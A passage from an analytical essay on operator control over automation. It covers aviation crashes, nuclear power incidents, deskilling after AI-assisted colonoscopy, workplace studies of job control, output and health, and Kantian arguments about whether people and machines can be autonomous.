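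On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off the MCAS software on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than twenty times with the trim switches on his control wheel, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people. MCAS had acted in bursts while the crew also faced a stall warning and conflicting speed and height readings, so the fault did not look much like the one in the checklist.

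Boeing then told airlines about the software and reminded pilots of the cut-out switches. When MCAS activated wrongly on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, the crew used those switches. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew turned the electric trim back on, the software pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. American and French investigators later complained that the Ethiopian report contained too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off thrust.

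Unlike the SAS 751 pilots, the pilots in the second crash had been warned. They used the control that Boeing recommended, but it did not give them enough control of the aircraft to recover. In the Uppsala model's terms, they had authority but little controllability.

### Restoring power by hand

On 25 July 2006, a short circuit in the switchyard outside the Forsmark nuclear plant sent large voltage swings into reactor 1. The reactor had four separate emergency power systems, each with batteries and a diesel generator. In two of them, the battery-backed supply shut itself down. Their generators started but could not connect, because connecting them required power from the supply that had failed. The European Nuclear Society adds that someone had installed a protective device with its electrical phases in the wrong order, which kept an alternative supply from connecting automatically. Many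 of the control room's readings disappeared. After 22 minutes, staff connected the missing supplies by hand.

Stensson and Jansson credit the staff's long experience and the manual controls with saving the situation, but these may have been less decisive than that implies. The plant needed only two of its four systems, and World Nuclear News' *Forsmark investigation* (2007) reports that the two working generators kept the reactor safe in the meantime. An event notice reproduced by the Laka Foundation likewise rates the cooling capability as more than adequate. But Lars-Olov Höglund, a former Forsmark director quoted in *Nuclear plant faced possible meltdown* (2006), called it "pure luck" that there was no meltdown. Both views can be right, because the reactor had enough power that day, but a fault that disabled two similar supplies at once might have disabled all four.

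It is also unclear how much the staff had to improvise. Stensson and Jansson rely on *The Forsmark incident 25th July 2006* (2007), a report by KSU, a training centre that the nuclear operators own. KSU concluded that the staff had followed their instructions and that simulator training had proved valuable. Stensson and Jansson object that no simulator could have prepared them for this event, because everyone believed that the backup supplies worked. KSU had an interest in praising its own kind of training, but the objection goes too far, because a procedure can include steps for reconnecting a failed supply even if nobody foresaw the cause of the failure. Forsmark is good evidence for keeping manual controls and people who can use them, but weaker evidence that those people need freedom from procedures.

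The Swedish regulator, SKI, was more critical of the plant's management. In *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), SKI noted that the incident had released no radioactivity but that it had placed Forsmark under special supervision. SKI also objected that managers had waited until the next day to order a cold shutdown.

At Fukushima Daiichi, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside electricity, and the tsunami then destroyed nearly all the emergency generators. Three reactors also lost battery power. The staff improvised, and at unit 3 they connected batteries to the relief valves, which lowered the pressure enough to pump in water again. Then the water ran out, and later an explosion injured workers and wrecked the hoses and fire engines they were preparing for unit 2. Three reactors melted down.

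Fukushima is a poor example for the argument about unforeseen events, because the regulators and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power. The Japanese parliament's commission therefore called the disaster "man-made". Better process control by the operators on shift could not have made up for the missing flood protection. At Fukushima Daini, a few kilometres south of the damaged plant, one outside power line survived. Workers there laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in roughly a day and brought all four reactors to a cold shutdown.

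Knowledge of the system probably mattered at Daiichi, although Stensson and Jansson judge that it was largely irrelevant. Unit 1 had a condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps, but its valves had closed. Staff at the emergency headquarters believed for hours that it was working, and none of the operators on shift had ever run it. Knowing sooner that the condenser was not working might not have saved the reactor, but it would have changed what the staff tried first.

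### Colonoscopies without the assistant

These cases suggest that operators lose skills they do not practise, but they cannot show the loss happening. A Polish study of doctors who perform colonoscopies comes closer to showing it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove, and so keeps control authority.

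*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The centres did so at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, in which the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

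| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. They suggested that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors had not necessarily forgotten how to find adenomas, and might recover quickly.

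The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but other changes at the clinics could plausibly explain it. Once the clinics had introduced AI, the trial assigned examinations to be done with or without it, but the comparison between before and after the introduction was not randomised. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been busier or more tired. He also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose skill within three months.

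The third row of the table strengthens his case. In randomised trials, doctors have generally detected more adenomas with AI than without it, yet these doctors detected fewer with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Either their own contribution had declined too much for the software to make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed. A better test would be to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then compare both groups in unassisted examinations.

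If the effect is real, it matters for the design of work systems because this software only pointed things out, and doctors may still have searched less hard. In the pooled laboratory experiments, the harm grew most when automation began to choose the action.

### Rescues that leave no report

The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. When the software pushed the nose down, the crew switched off the stabiliser motor and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They had the same controls as the next day's crew, but they also had a third pilot in the cockpit. Their maintenance entry did not mention the stall warning or switching off the motor. Hardly anyone would have heard about their recovery if the aircraft had not crashed the next day.

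Air France 447 has a similar background. French investigators found more than a dozen earlier flights on which an A330 or A340 had lost its airspeed readings in cruise and the crew had kept control. Someone would therefore conclude that pilots cope well or badly when automation disengages, depending on whether they studied only those flights or only the accident.

Stensson and Jansson use SAS 751 as a case of lost control, while Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, include it among fourteen accidents in which pilots prevented a worse outcome. The two analyses cover different minutes of the flight. Stensson and Jansson chose their four cases to explore whether their framework was useful, and in all four the operators had lost control at some point, so the cases can't show how often operators with good edge awareness keep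 control, or how often those without it avoid bad consequences.

Successful automation also goes uncounted, because nobody investigates a flight on which the autopilot corrected for a gust or the thrust system responded properly to a failed engine. Investigators will overestimate the value of letting people override automation if they count only the cases where it made things worse, and underestimate that value if they count only pilots' mistakes.

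Hindsight adds to the problem. Stensson and Jansson write that the SAS crew could have overridden the throttles by "simply shifting the thrust levers". A reader who knows that the levers were moving and that both engines were about to fail can easily see this, but the captain knew neither fact and had less than a minute to find out.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. Air France 447 disproves the idea that a crew with full authority over a flyable aircraft will recover it. Cases can also reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to look for, such as a throttle that cancels most of a pilot's correction. But they cannot show whether giving operators more control would reduce accidents overall. That would take records of ordinary flights and shifts, including the faults that people and machines dealt with before they led to an accident. Sarter and colleagues list the lack of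 such data among the main gaps in aviation safety research.

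## Workplace studies of control, output and health

Factory managers want to know how often each machine stops and for how long, so factories keep records of ordinary days, which are scarce in aviation. Psychologists have used these records to test whether operators with more control produce more. Other researchers have followed office workers for years to see who falls ill. The factory research grew out of a study of British coal mines.

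### Coal mines and design principles

In 1951 Eric Trist, of the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described how mechanisation had changed work in coal mines. Before it, a pair of miners with a helper or two worked a short stretch of coal, doing every task themselves at their own pace. Coal cutters and conveyors then let miners work a face nearly 200 yards long. Engineers organised this "longwall" like a factory, with about forty men in three shifts. The first shift cut under the coal, the second moved the conveyor forward and the third loaded the coal.

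Working conditions are less predictable in a mine than in a factory. A roof fall or a badly cut stretch of coal held up every later shift, and the men who encountered the problem could seldom solve it because each had only one task. Managers had to coordinate the shifts from outside. Trist and Bamforth reported that miners blamed one another, stayed away from work and settled on a low level of output.

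Trist and other colleagues later found miners who used the same machinery but organised the work differently. On a "composite" longwall, the men could do several tasks, shared one pay note and carried on from wherever the last shift had stopped. One such face produced 95 per cent of its estimated potential, compared with 78 per cent on a conventional face in the same seam. Its men missed about 8 per cent of shifts, compared with 20 per cent on the conventional face. The difference is large, but it comes from only two faces, and the composite group differed in its pay and membership as well as in its control over the work.

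The sociotechnical approach, which grew out of these studies, holds that designers should plan the machinery and the social organisation of work together. Albert Cherns, a British social scientist, set out its principles in 1976. Under "minimal critical specification", designers should specify no more than is essential. They may have to specify what a job must achieve, but can usually leave the method to the people who do it. Cherns also wanted workers to control "variances", meaning deviations from what the designers planned, as close as possible to where they arise. He criticised separate inspection departments because, when inspectors find faults at the end of the line, the people who caused them learn of them late or not at all.

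Both principles follow from the argument that designers cannot foresee every event. Neither is easy to apply, because designers may disagree about what is essential and the person closest to a problem can't always see its effects. For example, a dispatcher who holds back a train to solve a conflict may cause a worse conflict in the next control area.

In 1992 John Kelly pooled 31 studies of job redesign, excluding laboratory work and studies that only compared existing jobs. Better-designed jobs clearly made people more satisfied but did not consistently make them more productive. Toby Wall, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, and his colleagues had earlier found a similar result with self-managing groups in a factory.

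### Letting operators correct faults

Wall's group then studied automated machines, where the person watching may be able to prevent a stoppage or end it quickly. In *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) compared two ways of dividing the work on computer-controlled assembly machines. Under specialist control, the more common arrangement, operators ran and monitored the machines, and engineers or other specialists dealt with problems. Under operator control, operators dealt with most problems themselves.

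In one study, a group of operators changed from specialist to operator control. Downtime fell, especially on "high-variance" systems, which had more operating problems. The operators also found their work more satisfying and felt under less pressure, even though they had more responsibility.

Downtime could have fallen for either of two reasons, since

downtime = number of stoppages × average length of a stoppage.

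Suppose a hypothetical machine stops ten times a week for 12 minutes each, for a total of 120 minutes of downtime. If operators no longer have to wait for an engineer and each stoppage lasts 8 minutes, downtime falls to 80 minutes. If they instead learn to prevent four of the ten stoppages, it falls to 72. The totals are almost the same, but control saves time on each fault in the first case, while in the second it gives operators knowledge they use to prevent faults.

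Two of the researchers re-examined the downtime figures to find out whether the redesign had prevented faults or only made repairs quicker. Operators had received training in basic maintenance and fault correction as part of the redesign. The number of stoppages had fallen, which clearly supported prevention. This is stronger evidence for operator control than a shorter wait for repairs would be, because a manager could also shorten the wait by hiring more engineers.

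Wall, Jackson and Davids (1992), in *Operator work design and robotics system performance*, studied a second, unplanned case, a robotics line where a new payment system had led operators to take more responsibility for managing faults. They had data on 101 shifts before the change and 127 after it. Uptime improved progressively, at first because operators responded faster and shortened each stoppage, and later because they also prevented faults.

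This sequence makes sense if operators can use their new authority at once but need time to learn what causes the faults. It also fits Bainbridge's view that people learn a process by acting on it. A trial of a few weeks might therefore measure only the quicker repairs and underestimate the value of operator control.

But the 228 shifts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from one line. Any other change there at the same time, such as a new supervisor, a new supplier or ageing robots, would have affected all the later shifts. The payment system is another obvious explanation, since operators may have responded faster to earn more. It is a weaker explanation for the delay before they began to prevent faults, although better-paid operators would also have had more reason to learn.

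Giving operators responsibility did not always work. *Realizing the potential of empowerment* (2001) describes operators of complex machinery who had taken over more of the fault management without the expected rise in performance. An investigation suggested that they lacked suitable feedback, so the researchers arranged for them to receive specific, prompt information about the faults they could correct themselves. Operators then called out engineers less and less often, and the machines were in productive use more of the time.

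After the feedback began, the operators reported that they shared more knowledge and were less likely to make expensive mistakes, but not that they felt more motivated. In this plant, more authority improved performance only once better information came with it. The result supports the Uppsala researchers' emphasis on observability and counts against the common idea that control raises output mainly by motivating people.

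In all of these studies, operators gained authority that engineers had held before, while the machines went on doing the same work. The results therefore support moving decisions from specialists to operators, but they cannot show whether a person or a machine should have final authority in an emergency. Most of the faults were also not strictly unforeseen, since operators can learn to prevent a fault only if it recurs or resembles an earlier one.

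### Where control pays

The larger gain on high-variance machines suggests why earlier job redesigns had mixed results. Giving workers permission to fix problems has little effect on output if problems are rare.

Operator control saves more time on less predictable machines partly because those machines have more faults. If control saves ten minutes per fault, it saves 200 minutes a week on a machine with 20 faults and ten minutes on a machine with one. The total benefit rises with uncertainty even though control works equally well on every fault. To show that uncertainty makes control more effective, a researcher would have to find a larger saving per fault, or a larger percentage reduction in stoppages, on the less predictable machine. A factory manager deciding where to spend a training budget needs to know only the total time saved on each machine.

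Wright and Cordery (1999), in *Production Uncertainty as a Contextual Moderator of Employee Reactions to Job Design*, tested a psychological version of the idea on production operators in waste-water treatment. They define production uncertainty as the extent to which a qualified person meets unexpected problems on the job. The level of uncertainty affected how job control related to job satisfaction and to intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake). Wright and Cordery measured attitudes, so downtime cannot explain the result, and the result does not show that the plants treated water any better.

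Two of the same researchers, with David Morrison and Wall, later followed teams over time to study performance. *The impact of autonomy and task uncertainty on team performance* (Cordery, Morrison and colleagues, 2010) reported that extra autonomy helped most where the work was uncertain. Wall's group and John Cordery's group in Australia did much of this work together, so confirmation from researchers with no stake in the theory would be valuable.

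*Integrated manufacturing, empowerment, and company performance* (Patterson, West and Wall, 2004) examined 80 manufacturers. Companies that gave shop-floor workers richer jobs and more skills performed better afterwards, even after accounting for earlier performance. This control addresses the objection that successful companies simply have more money to treat people well. However, good managers may both empower their workers and make other good decisions. The measure also combined job enrichment with training, so the study cannot separate the effect of discretion from that of skill.

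### Having control and feeling in control

Most workplace research relies on asking people how much control they have. In a chapter of Cooper and Robertson's *International Review of Industrial and Organizational Psychology* (2004), Wall, Stephen Wood and Desmond Leach point out that the usual questionnaires hardly separate role empowerment, the added responsibility people get for their own tasks, from psychological empowerment, which is how empowered they feel. A scale for the feeling includes the statement "I have considerable opportunity for independence and freedom in how I do my job", and a scale for the job itself has almost the same sentence. Agreement between the two scales may therefore show only that people gave the same answer to nearly the same question.

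They recommend measuring the job independently, for example by having someone else describe it, and measuring performance from records. One study in their review at least asked supervisors to rate the performance of 337 employees of a service company. The employees answered questions about whether they felt that their work was meaningful, that they were competent, that they had a choice in how to do their work and that it had an impact. Only the feeling of competence predicted the ratings when the researchers held the other three constant, though a feeling of choice may still matter to the person who has it.

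Interviews can show what people mean by autonomy. For *In control or out of control?* (2023), Bardmann, Ruiner and colleagues interviewed 24 people at German airports about working with systems that automate some decisions. One pilot said he had autonomy over everything because he could switch off the autopilot at the push of a button. Another thought that digital systems reduced autonomy by making pilots follow more and more procedures that other people had written. These views need not conflict, because the first pilot was describing control authority and the second job discretion.

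Bardmann and colleagues also conclude that people perceive more autonomy where they work with fewer of these systems, and they contrast the pilots with ground staff. But they interviewed only one member of ground staff, who said that no computer gave him instructions and that his job could not be automated. His account illustrates the idea, but one interview cannot establish a difference between occupations.

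### Demands, control and strain

More control can also give operators more to worry about, because an operator who is allowed to repair an expensive machine can also ruin it. In *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues therefore treated control separately from cognitive demand, responsibility for production and social interaction, each of which can affect strain and satisfaction differently.

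The most influential theory of how job demands and control combine is the demand-control model, which the American sociologist Robert Karasek proposed in 1979. In the model, strain depends on how demanding a job is and how much "decision latitude" it allows. The worst jobs have high demands and low latitude, a combination now known as job strain. Jobs high in both are "active" and give people a chance to learn. Karasek tested the model with national surveys from Sweden and the United States, and found the most exhaustion and depression among workers with demanding jobs and little latitude.

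Decision latitude is broader than job discretion because it combines authority to make decisions with the use of skill, including whether a job requires people to learn new things. A surgeon following a strict protocol would still score fairly high because surgery takes skill. Skilled jobs are also better paid and more respected, so the measure is likely to pick up some of the benefits of social position.

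The model can also mean two different things. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of people in undemanding jobs with plenty of control are exhausted, and that high demands and low control each add 5 percentage points on their own. If the effects simply add up, 20 per cent of people in high-strain jobs will be exhausted, and more control will help by the same amount whether work is busy or quiet. If control protects people against demands, the figure will be higher than 20 per cent, because people in high-strain jobs lack that protection, and an employer could make a heavy workload tolerable by giving people more say over it.

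Jan Häusser and three colleagues reviewed 83 studies of job demands, control and well-being in 2010. The larger studies generally supported separate effects of demands and control on well-being, but the evidence that control protects workers from the effects of high demands was weak. It is therefore risky for an employer to justify a heavier workload on the grounds that it comes with more discretion.

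### Civil servants and heart disease

The Whitehall II study made control at work a subject of medical research. It began in 1985 with 10,308 civil servants aged 35 to 55 in London offices. Those in the lowest grades developed more heart disease than those at the top. Poverty and dangerous machinery could not account for much of this difference, because nearly all the participants had secure desk jobs.

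In 1997 Hans Bosma, Michael Marmot and colleagues reported that people who had described their job control as low on two occasions, three years apart, had 1.93 times the odds of later reporting heart disease as people who had described it as high both times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 2.77). Employment grade, a gloomy temperament and the usual risk factors did not explain the difference. Job demands were not related to heart disease, so the result supports the importance of control but not Karasek's model, which combines control with demands.

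The researchers also had personnel managers rate the control each job allowed, independently of the person in it. Low control on these ratings was also associated with more heart disease. This helps with the problem of perceived control, because a worker who feels ill or unhappy cannot lower a rating that somebody else makes. However, a manager judging a post is likely to consider its seniority, which makes the ratings harder to separate from rank.

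Rank matters because people do not end up in jobs at random. Those with more control tend to have had richer parents, more schooling and better health as children. Researchers can adjust for employment grade, but two people in the same grade may still differ in all these ways. If people with more control within a grade also tend to have had these advantages, control will still predict illness after the adjustment, even if it has no effect on health. Causation can also run the other way, because poor health can keep people out of better jobs.

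Research that relies on self-reported illness can be misleading. In a 2002 study of 5,606 Scottish men, John Macleod, George Davey Smith and colleagues found that men who felt more stressed reported much more angina but had no more heart disease on objective measures, and perhaps less. People who report more stress apparently also report more symptoms, and the stressed men in this group tended to have better jobs. The study measured stress, not control, but the early Whitehall results also relied partly on self-reported illness.

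### The pooled analysis of 2012

Mika Kivimäki and colleagues avoided much of that problem by using records of hospital admissions and deaths. They pooled individual data from 13 European studies covering 197,473 people without heart disease at the start. About 15 per cent had job strain. Over an average of seven and a half years, 2,358 people had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease. After adjustment for age and sex, the risk was 1.23 times as high for people with job strain as for the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 1.37). Further adjustment for socioeconomic position lowered the figure to about 1.17.

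The pool included previously unpublished results on this question, which showed a considerably smaller effect than the published ones. Ida Madsen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2017 pooled analysis of job strain and clinical depression.

| Outcome | Relative risk with job strain, published data | Relative risk with job strain, unpublished data |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease (2012) | 1.43 | 1.16 |
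| Clinical depression (2017) | 1.77 | 1.27 |

Researchers and journals probably prefer striking results, so anyone who reads only the published studies will overestimate the risk. The unpublished figures are still above one, which indicates a raised risk. In the heart study, the association also persisted when Kivimäki and his colleagues excluded the first years of follow-up. This makes it less likely that the association arose because early heart disease made people find their work harder.

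To see how much this matters for a population, let p be the share of people with job strain and R the relative risk. If strain really causes the extra cases, the share of all cases due to it is

p(R − 1) ÷ [1 + p(R − 1)].

With p = 0.153 and R = 1.23, this is about 0.034, or 3.4 per cent of cases. The study recorded about 1.6 cases per 1,000 people a year, so job strain would add roughly one case a year among every 2,800 people who have it, which is a small change for any one person. Smoking adds far more risk, but job strain affects a great many workers.

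The analysis did not isolate control, because job strain combines low control with high demands. The harm could come from high demands, or from low control alone, as in Whitehall. More recent work has mostly studied such combinations. Mathilde Lavigne-Robichaud and colleagues followed 6,465 white-collar workers in Quebec for 18 years and reported in 2023 that men with either job strain or poor rewards for their effort had about 1.5 times the risk of heart disease. The result for women was inconclusive.

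Comparing people who are given more control with people whose control stays the same would provide better evidence on cause. Matt Egan and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of workplaces that had tried to increase employees' control. They found some signs of better health where control had actually increased, but signs of worse health in a few schemes that employers introduced alongside redundancies. None of the studies assigned people at random.

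Phyllis Moen, Erin Kelly and colleagues later ran a trial with 867 employees in the technology division of a large American company. They randomly assigned work groups either to carry on as before or to join a programme that gave employees more say over when and where they worked and trained managers to be more supportive. A year later, employees in the programme reported less burnout and stress and more job satisfaction than the others. Because assignment was random, selection into jobs cannot explain the difference. But the programme combined control with support, so the trial cannot separate their effects, and the employees rated their own well-being knowing they had received something new. A trial of this length is also far too short to show whether control prevents heart disease.

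### Algorithmic management and AI tools

Software now makes some decisions that supervisors used to make, such as assigning tasks, setting schedules and rating performance. Researchers call this algorithmic management. A delivery driver whose app chooses the route and times each stop may have full authority over the vehicle but almost no job discretion.

Software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers is already common. In 2025 the OECD published a survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, which broadly counted any software of this kind. About 90 per cent of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79 per cent on average in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. More than a quarter of the managers worried that they could not easily follow a tool's logic, and a similar share worried about workers' health. However, the survey did not ask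 workers, and managers are a poor source on how much freedom their staff still have.

In 2022 the EU's agency for safety and health at work asked about 27,000 workers how digital technology affected them. Just over half said that it determined the speed or pace of their work, but only 19 per cent said that it reduced their autonomy. Many may not count pace as part of autonomy, or may have gained freedom in other ways. Some had probably always worked at a machine's pace and noticed no reduction. A researcher who asked only about autonomy would therefore conclude that the technology restricted far fewer people than one who asked about pace would.

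*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025), by Suqing Wu and colleagues, describes four online experiments in which more than 3,500 people did office-style writing and planning tasks. Those who used a chatbot for one task and then did another alone felt more in control during the second, but also more bored and less interested. The tasks took minutes, and people may respond differently to a tool they use every day.

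Operators may even ask for more automation. In *Being in Control*, Svensson (2025) used interviews and a questionnaire to study electric power control rooms, particularly those that run the high-voltage grid. Wind and solar power have made the grid more volatile, and operators' work has shifted from monitoring towards acting. In the Nordic countries, trading periods are shrinking from 60 minutes to 15. Operators have mostly activated one kind of reserve power by telephone, and the grid companies are now automating this.

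The operators who run the grid broadly wanted more automation because the system had become so complex. In Karasek's terms, they were willing to give up some control to reduce the demands on them. They also doubted whether new systems would work, because of how their employers had introduced earlier ones. Svensson expects automation to make the job more passive again, which would make failures harder to handle, and recommends recurrent training so that operators can still run the grid by hand. Researchers could test these forecasts by comparing how operators deal with disturbances before and after the change to automatic reserves, much as Wall and his colleagues compared shifts on the robotics line.

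## The ethical argument that autonomy makes people ends and not means

Suppose the grid companies automate their reserves, power cuts become rarer, and the operators are healthier and less rushed. Only the ethical claim would then give a reason to object. Writers who make this claim usually rely on Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a short book about the basis of morality that has little to do with employment.

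### Autonomy and dignity in the Groundwork

Kant starts from the idea that moral duties bind people whatever they want. Most practical rules apply only to someone with a particular aim, and Kant calls these hypothetical imperatives. "Change the oil if you want the engine to last", for example, does not apply to a person who has no engine. A categorical imperative, such as "do not make false promises", applies to everyone, including people who would gain by breaking it.

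Kant tests a principle of action by asking whether the person acting on it could also will it as a law for everyone. His best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the lie would no longer work. The borrower therefore wants other people to keep a rule from which he exempts himself.

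Kant restates the principle as the formula of humanity, which says that people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Humanity here is roughly the capacity to set goals and act for reasons. The word "merely" matters because people use one another as means all the time, as a passenger uses a train driver to get to work. A false promise to repay a loan is different because the lender could not agree to it. He believes he will be repaid, and he can't share the purpose of an act that depends on deceiving him.

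Kant uses autonomy to explain how a law can bind people unconditionally. A law that someone obeys only to earn a reward or avoid a penalty is hypothetical, because it binds them only as long as they care about the reward or penalty. Kant infers that an unconditional law must get its authority from the will itself, so the person subject to the law must also be its author, through reason. He calls this property of the will autonomy. A will that takes its law from elsewhere, such as a desire or a threat, is heteronomous.

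Gransche points out in *Normgiving Technology?* that a self-given law need not be one the person invented. People can find a rule in their society or its traditions and acknowledge it as binding on themselves. An operator who follows somebody else's safety procedure because she sees that it protects her colleagues therefore acts autonomously.

Kant then argues that autonomy is the ground of the dignity of every rational being. For him, a thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and dignity if nothing can. He reasons that lawgiving determines the worth of everything else, so it must itself have a worth beyond price. This step is open to doubt, because a judge at a flower show can decide what every flower is worth without having that kind of worth herself. The philosopher Rae Langton has made a similar objection to Christine Korsgaard's modern version of the argument.

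Kant's examples of price and dignity are awkward to apply to work. He writes that skill and diligence in work have a market price, while keeping promises and acting kindly on principle have inner worth. On this passage alone, a railway that replaces a dispatcher's skill with a program has exchanged one thing with a price for another. It would violate the dispatcher's dignity only if it treated the person as replaceable too.

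### Workers described as devices

Howard Rosenbrock, a British control engineer, thought that his profession treated people as means. In a 1981 essay he described an almost fully automatic light bulb factory where people did the few jobs that the designers had failed to automate. One worker picked up a glass bulb, checked it for flaws and put it back every four and a half seconds. Another used tweezers to place a short piece of aluminium wire inside a coil at the same pace.

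In *Machines with a Purpose* (1990), Rosenbrock traced such jobs to the way engineers learn to describe the world. Science explains events by their causes and leaves out purposes. Engineers trained in it describe a worker, like any other component, as a device that receives inputs and produces outputs. They then design a job that uses only the functions in that description. The description then looks true because the worker has little chance to do anything else.

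He did not think that physics forces this description on anyone. Light is the standard example of why it doesn't. A ray passing from air into water bends at the surface so that

sin(angle in air) ÷ sin(angle in water) = speed in air ÷ speed in water,

where both angles are measured from the perpendicular. This is a causal law, since the ray reaches the surface and changes direction there. But a physicist can derive exactly the same path by assuming that light takes the quickest route between two points, as if it had a purpose. Control engineers can likewise describe one and the same controller as reacting to errors or as minimising a cost. When both descriptions predict the same events, science gives engineers no reason to describe people only in terms of causes. Rosenbrock wanted them to design technology around people's skills and purposes, and in the 1980s he led a project in Manchester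 on a computer-controlled lathe that the machinist, and not a separate office, would program.

This removes an obstacle to the ethical claim but doesn't establish it. If a ray of light has a purpose in this sense, so does a thermostat, and nobody owes a thermostat respect. Kant thought dignity requires more than pursuing a goal. It requires the capacity to judge by a law and to act on that judgement. In 1788 he wrote that if people were free only in the sense that their own ideas drove them, they would be no freer than a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once wound up.

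Rosenbrock's explanation of how bad jobs arise is also incomplete. An engineer who really thought of workers as devices would be unlikely to use such a versatile one just to lift a bulb every few seconds. Cheap labour explains the job at least as well. Taylor separated planning from doing to raise output, and the factories that Wall's group studied ran the same machines with both narrow and broad jobs. But the ethical objection does not depend on the engineer's motives, because the job with the tweezers uses hardly any of the worker's judgement in any case.

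### A right to be wrong

Stensson and Jansson made the most direct link between Kant and automation in a 2014 article in *Ergonomics*. Engineers often call a machine autonomous if it manages itself more intelligently than ordinary automation does. Stensson and Jansson object that this usage ignores Kant's distinction between autonomy and heteronomy and implies qualities that technology cannot have. In their view, an autonomous agent cannot be controlled from outside and has a right to be wrong, justified by accountability and insight into real-life values.

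A right to be wrong is best understood as a claim against other people, that they may not take a decision away from someone merely because that person might get it wrong. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1981 that rights often work like this. A right to vote would be worth little if it covered only votes for the best candidate. On this reading, a dispatcher who chooses the worse of two trains to send first has made a mistake and may have to answer for it, but the decision was still the dispatcher's to make.

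"Externally uncontrollable" is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it would exclude everybody, since a locked door controls what a person can do. Kant made the narrower claim that others can force people to act but cannot force them to adopt a goal as their own. This is a plausible account of what remains uncontrollable in a person, but it implies that no employer could take away a worker's autonomy.

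The justification also makes the right conditional. If insight and accountability entitle operators to decide, operators who lose their insight lose part of their entitlement. Bainbridge argued that people who only monitor automation do lose it. An employer could then deny operators practice, find that they no longer understand the process, and cite that ignorance as grounds for giving them even less authority. Stensson and Jansson could reply that the employer caused the ignorance and so may not take advantage of it, but they would then need a reason for giving operators control that does not depend on operators' current insight.

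Stensson and Jansson's model combines six sources of confusion about technology into a vicious circle and predicts two problems, both of which reduce human authority. They also blame the loss of Air France 447 on a "vicious circle culture" in design, which regards predictable behaviour as sufficient and enforces it through abstract models of control. Such a circle could form because pilots who practise less handle failures worse, which strengthens the case for relying on the machine. Calling the machine autonomous adds to the confusion, because it suggests that the machine has its own judgement and obscures the fact that people decided what it should do.

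There is some evidence that a name can make people trust a machine too much. In 2019 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked about 2,000 drivers about partly automated driving systems, telling them only what each system was called. For "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using the system, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of four other names. The survey does not show that a misleading name leads designers or managers to reduce operators' authority, which is a bigger part of the theory and would be harder to test.

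### Whether a machine can be autonomous

In *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, Chiodo (2021) asks why people apply Kant's word "autonomy" to machines at all. She argues that people increasingly call their machines autonomous while behaving more like automatic devices themselves. In her example, Google displayed the wrong university beside her name and answered each of her corrections with the same automatic email. The error disappeared only after she spoke to a person at a former publisher, whose website contained the old information.

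Her second example is closer to workplace control. She sat on a university committee that used an automated system to assess publications, and the system sometimes misjudged unusual cases. Chiodo thinks the committee kept using it partly to save time and partly because members could blame the system when something went wrong. For Kant, autonomy makes people responsible and therefore open to blame, so people who want to escape blame have a motive to give up their autonomy. The British dispatcher who left the route-setting program alone for fear of blame had the same motive. Two anecdotes can't establish a trend across a whole society, but they do suggest that operators don't always want the control that the ethical argument would give them.

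Chiodo also argues from etymology. Autonomy comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", whereas she traces automation to Greek words for acting offhand or by chance. This contrast does not fit modern machines well, since an automated system normally follows fixed rules and is more predictable than the person it replaces. Gransche remarks that anyone who corrects a usage by appealing to an older one can be corrected by appeal to one older still, which is another reason not to settle the matter by etymology. In ancient Greece, autonomy was the right of states to make their own laws. Kant applied the word to persons, much as engineers later applied it to machines.

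Gransche nevertheless agrees that machines are not autonomous in Kant's sense, because their designers determine the rules they follow. A self-driving car can choose among routes to Munich, but it cannot decide to stay at home and run its engine for pleasure, and buyers would not want one that could. Chatbots now refuse some requests, which makes a machine that declines a task easier to imagine than it is with the car, but they refuse because their developers trained them to.

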